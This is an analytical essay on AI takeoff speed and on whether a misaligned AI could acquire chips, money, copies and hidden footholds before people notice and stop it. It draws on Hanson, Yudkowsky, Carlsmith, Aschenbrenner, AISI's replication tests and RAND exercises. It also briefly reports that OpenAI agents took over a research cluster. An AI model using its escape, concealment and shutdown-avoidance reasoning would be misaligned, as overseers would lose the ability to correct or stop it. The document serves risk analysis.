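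A fast takeoff could happen without foom, in which one project outgrows the rest, because many companies could speed up together. Hanson's doubts are mainly about foom. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still predicts, by extrapolating from earlier economic transitions, that AI will bring another one sometime in the next few centuries. He expects it to last about a decade and to leave the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, doubling every few months or faster.

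But Hanson expects that growth to be spread widely, because individual innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. He argues that for foom to happen, a small venture would have to find one extraordinarily powerful innovation, keep its rivals from using it throughout the explosion, and manage its own enormous internal coordination problems. He also told AI Impacts that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in most fields. If AI depended unusually heavily on a few great discoveries, he would expect a few AI papers to get an unusually large share of the citations.

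Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson imagined a company asking investors for money, claiming that its tools could improve one another so quickly that the company would soon take over much of the world economy. He thought investors would be right to laugh, because companies have always used tools to make better tools, and none has left everyone else behind, since each gets most of what it needs from the rest of the economy.

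Yudkowsky replied that those tools had never improved the minds that designed them. Computers help engineers design better computers, but the engineers' brains stay the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making the next improvement, so he didn't expect past rates of innovation to be a good guide to its progress. Evolution also suggested to him that a modest change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in structure, yet humans have been to the moon.

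Hanson thought the difference came largely from culture. Humans could share and accumulate discoveries, and even then they took many thousands of years to build civilisation. His explanation supports the view that many AIs will advance by learning from each other, rather than that a single AI will overtake the rest by thinking alone.

Yudkowsky also expected a self-improving system either to run out of improvements quickly or to explode, because a steady takeoff would need the returns to be almost exactly right. He is correct that the pace stays steady forever only if r is exactly 1. But the eight-year example above shows that the pace can stay fairly steady for a long time if r is near 1, so a gradual takeoff doesn't require such an unlikely coincidence.

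AI Impacts later looked for sudden leaps in 37 historical trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. The largest leap came with nuclear weapons, which improved on the energy per unit of weight of earlier explosives by about 7,000 years' worth of progress. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

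Large leaps therefore do happen, but not often. They are probably rarer than the study suggests, since the researchers partly sought out trends where they expected to find one. Most of the leaps also appeared on only one measure. The atomic bomb came closer to foom than the other examples, but the United States held its monopoly for only four years and did not conquer the world with it. Sudden leaps also have little to do with feedback loops, since an intelligence explosion could consist entirely of small improvements, as long as each came sooner than the last.

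*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether economic history can help predict how fast AI would grow. If somebody dropped a nuclear bomb on New York, we would predict the effects from physics, not from past rates of economic change. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating AI's growth. I think another comment made the better point against foom (a sudden, runaway increase in AI capability), which is that a project can't use superintelligence to hide its early growth from its owners, because it doesn't have superintelligence yet.

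Since 2008, several companies have built leading models of similar ability within months of each other, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But a short lead would matter more in a fast takeoff. If progress were ten times faster, a company three months ahead would be ahead by what now takes two and a half years. Ideas would have to leak to rivals ten times faster to keep the gap in ability the same.

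### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out to test whether an explosion has begun. They are nine economists, two of whom work at METR. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires that

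(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better software) > 1

The return to research is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because software efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks, and put the last factor at about 6.5. The middle factor, which is how much each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, therefore has to be at least 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5), or about 15%.

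They then estimated how much each point now adds to productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

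Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. They also think "four times" is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers' estimates of their own gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

However, the conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their estimate of 9%. (Research resources may have grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up.)

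An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have brought a gain of about 19%. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is very loose and only a first draft, and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

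They see several ways an acceleration could fade after it starts. AI might speed up only some parts of the work. For example, if programmers were using half of a chip's capacity, an AI that wrote perfect code could at most double the chip's output. AI might also keep getting better at improving benchmark scores without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. Such a narrow acceleration would give society more time to adapt, unless the narrow skills included a dangerous one like hacking.

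Politics could also slow the loop if progress continues to depend on more chips, because people can refuse to host the data centres that house them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measuring AI's share of the research

Most figures on AI doing AI research come from companies reporting on their own work. These companies have a commercial reason to make their models look useful, although a company worried about regulation might prefer to make them look less powerful.

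| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026; 26% in August | Anthropic, about itself |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
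| How often Anthropic's model made a better research decision than people | 50% for models released in 2025; 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents | Near $0 a day in February 2026; about $600 in late August | OpenAI, about itself |
| AI agents' contribution to a public contest in training small models | Small so far | METR, independently |

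Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots, whose snippets of code people pasted into their own work, to agents that write whole files. In a newer index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a fault in Claude's judgement could affect the result.

The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of the research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the gain could be larger. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

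METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled could also be right if the acceleration was recent or if METR measured progress differently. But a doubled pace alone doesn't show that the feedback loop is self-sustaining, because the company's staff and computing power were growing at the same time.

OpenAI's spending figure comes from a chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog. Willison (2026) guessed that the chart's steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably wouldn't use $600 of computing a day if it were useless, but spending doesn't measure research output, since running more agents on bad ideas would also raise it.

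METR's independent test is small but useful because it compares people and AI by the cost of each improvement, so a company can't raise its score just by using AI more. The test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, giving each up to $10,000 to spend.

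Naam's doubts about benchmarks apply here too. If AI is much weaker at messy, real work than its scores imply, the Epoch index may overstate how much each new model helps researchers, and the feedback from better AI to faster AI research could stay weak while scores keep rising. But AI research is the work AI developers understand best and can test most easily, so it may be the first kind of messy work where AI does as well as its scores imply.

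Better data would narrow the disagreement considerably. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also want direct measurements of how much each new model adds. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, because a company could automate most of its research without anyone outside noticing. They think governments must prepare before an explosion starts, since it would move faster than normal policymaking. That advice makes sense even if the probability of an explosion is modest, because a reporting rule would impose little burden and would take longer to pass than Davidson's shortest takeoffs would last.

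## Whether a system could secure its own resources before it is stopped

A fast takeoff leaves people less time to react, but a misaligned system would need time as well. A program on its developer's computers relies on chips, electricity and a network connection that other people can switch off. To escape correction, it would have to secure resources that nobody could take away, and finish before people had responded:

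time to secure resources < time to notice + attribute + decide + stop

Deciding what to do counts as a separate stage of the response because officials may know what has gone wrong and still hesitate. Suppose a company needs two days to notice a failure, three to trace it, one to decide what to do and half a day to shut the system down. It would stop a system that needs a month to secure its resources well before it finished, but would be too late to stop one that needs three days. Even if better monitoring cut the first stage to an hour, the response would take about four and a half days, which is still too slow to stop the faster system. OpenAI's responses in 2026 took from hours to weeks.

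How quickly a system acquires resources also affects how quickly people respond. A system that seized thousands of chips overnight would probably set off alarms, which would shorten the response time. One that moved slowly enough to stay hidden could take months and still secure its resources before it was stopped, because people can't respond until somebody notices.

### What it would need

| What the system needs | What would slow it down | What would speed it up |
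|---|---|---|
| Computing power it controls | Advanced chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in large data centres | Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it |
| Money | An AI can't legally own property, and its earnings go to its owner | It can work all day in many copies, and it may already handle its owner's money |
| People or machines to act for it | People have to trust it, and capable robots are scarce | Many people already take instructions online, and software controls more machines every year |
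| The ability to survive a determined response | It depends on power stations and chip factories that need human workers | Copies in many places are hard to find, and people may depend on the system too much to switch it off |

How fast a system could get rich depends heavily on its rate of return. To turn $10,000 into $100 million, it would have to double its money a little over 13 times. That would take more than a year if the money doubled every month, but only about three months if it doubled every week. Either rate would be extraordinary for a human investor, and banks would probably notice sums that large.

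Robots may be the scarcest of these resources today. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, think the benefits of advanced robots will probably outweigh the risks in many settings. But they see a growing danger to national security if AGI can control large numbers of robots.

Survival is partly a contest between copying and removal. If each copy of a system makes b new copies a week, and people then find and remove a share d of all the copies, the number of copies grows only if

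(1 + b) × (1 − d) > 1

If each copy of the system makes one more every week, people have to remove more than half of the copies every week to reduce their number. If they remove 60%, 100 copies become 80 after a week, but if they remove only 40%, 100 become 120. The copies would eventually run short of chips, which would help the people removing them.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Davis doubts that great intelligence brings great power. He told AI Impacts that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however much he knew. He had raised the same doubt in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse,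 since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. He also thought extra speed only saves time, because a slower machine can do the same things if people wait.

In 2015, four years before Davis mentioned the village, Rob Bensinger answered the review in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He imagined sending somebody a thousand years into the past with whatever modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and thought that person could conceivably dominate the period in wealth and power. He also considered saving time a huge advantage. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

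A misaligned AI would be somewhere between Davis's traveller, who arrives with only his knowledge among people who can see he is a stranger, and Bensinger's, who arrives with equipment that took other people centuries to develop. It would have most of humanity's published knowledge and be surrounded by computers it could use, so it would be much better placed than Davis's traveller. But everyone else would have modern technology too. To get ahead of them, it would have to invent something better and then have it built, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the construction of a factory. Bensinger concedes part of this in a note, saying that if a discovery first requires a giant particle accelerator, an AI's speed matters less and people could monitor and regulate more easily.

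Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops Davis's doubt further. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is more powerful because of other people's discoveries and his place in a society with shops, banks and laws. An AI could learn the discoveries by reading, but people might refuse to give it a job, a vote or the right to own anything. Intelligence also doesn't seem to give people much power over each other. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

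She also thinks people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century, working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might therefore speed up a weapons project but be unable to carry one out alone.

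This is a good argument about a single AI, but developers run many copies of the same model. Chan and colleagues thought one company could run millions of copies as good as top researchers. Together, those copies would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters, and so does the share of it that serves the AIs' own goals. If nearly all the copies do their assigned work, the rest may be too few to gain power quickly. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

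### Cutting off computing power

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner argued that governments could stop a rogue system by controlling its computing power. He expected whoever had the most computing power to be the most powerful, and chips are physical objects that a government can seize or destroy. If a misaligned system began to cause havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. He thought a takeover would require most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power, and saw no reason why people would let a system have that much.

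Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that training takes the most computing power. Once trained, a system might be a serious threat with only a small part of the world's supply, and it could improve its own software to need even less. It could buy computing power, steal it or persuade people to provide it. The dangerous work might also happen inside a company or a government, with official approval. The people able to cut the power might not be sure enough that anything was wrong, might think the downsides of intervening too great, or might face too many such projects to stop them all.

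How hard it is to stop a system from securing its own resources depends heavily on how much it needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 10 million advanced chips. If a system needs half of them, governments can stop it by securing slightly more than half. If it needs only 1,000, governments could secure 99.9% of the chips and still leave 10,000, ten times as many as it needs.

Aschenbrenner's plan is therefore most promising against a system that still has to grow, for example by training a more capable successor, and much weaker against one that is already dangerous at its present size. Missiles also help only with the last stage of the response, after somebody has decided to bomb a data centre that may belong to an American company and serve hospitals and banks.

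Aschenbrenner expects governments to be willing to act because he thinks society is far too cautious about new technology. He points out that American regulators halted a COVID-19 vaccine during the pandemic because of extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith found this somewhat reassuring, but gave gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as an example of too little caution. Governments could at least save time by tracking advanced chips beforehand, with inventories and built-in features that report a chip's location.

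The two also disagreed about what would happen after a failed attempt. Aschenbrenner could imagine a frightening warning shot leading to a worldwide moratorium, during which people would use safer AIs to solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that the system would have to be strong enough to make governments halt a very profitable industry but too weak to succeed, and that few systems might be both. He also didn't expect people to correct every smaller failure. If an AI copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there, the world might end up living with it, as it does with organised crime.

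### When switching off costs too much

Davis was confident in off switches, but not for an AI that runs a power grid. In his 2014 review, he recommended leaving power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs that people understand very well. Following that advice would avoid the problem, but a grid company might ignore it if AI ran the grid more cheaply.

Suppose switching off an AI that runs a power grid would cause a $50 billion blackout, while leaving it on would cause $1 trillion of damage if it were misaligned. Officials should switch it off if they think the chance of misalignment is above 5% (50 / 1,000). If they had kept an older control system ready and could change over for $1 billion, a chance above 0.1% would be enough. Without that backup, a misaligned AI wouldn't have to defend its off switch, because it could stay on by keeping the officials' estimate below 5%.

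### Tests of self-replication

To survive deletion, an AI system would probably have to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the skills this would take. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing power. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to. AISI published these findings on 18 December 2025, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) stresses that they come from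 controlled tests.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues designed RepliBench, AISI's main test in this area. They divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model out of its developer's systems, installing it on other computers and staying there for a long time. They concluded that the models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. On 15 of 20 kinds of task, the best of seven models AISI compared had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it passed that threshold for nine of the 20.

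Ten attempts is a lot for a system that has to avoid attention. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. It would also have to complete every stage of the process. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time, so on average nearly seven attempts would fail before one succeeded. Each failure would give anyone monitoring the system a chance to notice.

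But the tests are a poor guide to the latest models. The RepliBench results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* date from the third quarter of 2025, and they showed progress only in simplified environments. The research cluster that OpenAI's agents took over in July 2026 was a real environment, but OpenAI could still switch it off, so the agents hadn't secured resources of their own.

METR's assessments of newer models give some further evidence, though they measure software tasks rather than replication. The Mythos preview could do three-hour tasks fairly reliably. Staying hidden on somebody else's computers for months would be a much longer task, and one mistake could expose the system. But people would be more likely to miss a mistake if their monitoring had weaknesses like those METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

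### Surviving a determined response

In 2025 researchers at RAND studied an extreme case, whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

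Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction. Even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They thought engineered pandemics or extreme, deliberate global warming could cause extinction, but either would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going without people. Vermeer doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, but he supports more safety research.

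The need to keep running without people should make an early attack less attractive to an AI. If it killed the people who ran its power stations before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop working. But Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people have permanently lost control, an AI would be in no hurry and could carry out any plan it liked. This is a good objection to using extinction as the test, because a system that kept people working could end their ability to correct it long before it could do without them.

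RAND has also tried to find out how officials would respond to AI agents that were already loose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise whose participants played senior members of the American National Security Council. They first advised the president on a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

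The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. A mistaken attribution could therefore do more harm than a slow one, for example if the United States retaliated against China while the agents kept spreading. Many participants thought existing capabilities would be inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to stop agents that had spread so far. They wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, a plan written before the crisis, and secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure. The exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take, because the designers chose the one-week delay. They also assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercise leaves out most of the period when people could try to prevent that.

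If the agents had spread that far, the remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable, and all could do terrible damage to people.

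Vox explains that people consider such measures because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. This overstates the present problem, because a developer can still switch off its own model in every data centre it uses. The problem becomes that severe only once copies are running where the developer can't reach them.

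Defences put in place earlier would cost less. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, an optimistic assessment of whether practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect people from a terrorist group or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Nobody has shown that they would work against a system much more capable than their designers, but they could slow down weaker systems that were trying to acquire resources, which would be useful even if the defences eventually failed.

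### Resources that people hand over

People may also give AI systems resources that the systems would otherwise have to seize. A company might let an AI manage its suppliers and later its budget, and an army might let one plan deliveries and later direct drones. The handover could take 20 years and would not need to be secret, because nobody would be trying to prevent it. If the system then turned out to be misaligned, it would already have the resources it needed, and even a response within an hour might be too late.

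A system might secure resources without deceiving anyone. Carlsmith asked Aschenbrenner to imagine superintelligent chimpanzees that are extremely useful to people but want food and entertainment for themselves. He thought they could end up with a lot of power because some people would employ them despite knowing that they sometimes took more than they should.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, told 80,000 Hours that people might eventually seem too unreliable to involve in anything important. Employers today wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and it would be illegal. If machines made much better decisions than people, letting a person make an important one might seem just as irresponsible.

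Grace gives two reasons to expect AIs to acquire resources more slowly. People may avoid giving important jobs to AIs whose goals they can't verify, and the money AIs earn will go to their owners. Both obstacles are real, but they can weaken over time. Years of good service would make people trust a system more, whether or not it deserved that trust. Legal ownership protects people only while they can act on their rights, and an owner whose business can't run without an AI may be unable to bear the loss of switching it off.

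Aschenbrenner found it implausible that one system could seem harmless through years of testing and use, and that even rival countries would put it in charge of their armies. He thought that even one large military outside its control could prevent a takeover. Carlsmith imagined many different systems, and he expected them to take much of their power rather than wait for people to give it to them.

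Owners can limit their dependence on an AI system before they know whether it is misaligned. A grid company, for example, could run without its AI one day a month to check that its staff and backup equipment can still do the job. These tests would cost money, and competitors that skipped them would have lower costs, so regulators would probably have to require them.

A later AGI might find these resources easier to obtain. By 2060 the world could have far more robots, data centres and automated factories than in 2028, so a misaligned system would need to build much less for itself. But people could also have used the three extra decades to install backups and decide what AI should never control. A slower takeoff would give them more time to respond. Over ten years, they could notice that they were becoming too dependent on AI and take back some control, but in a two-week takeoff they would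 have to rely on whatever backups they already had.
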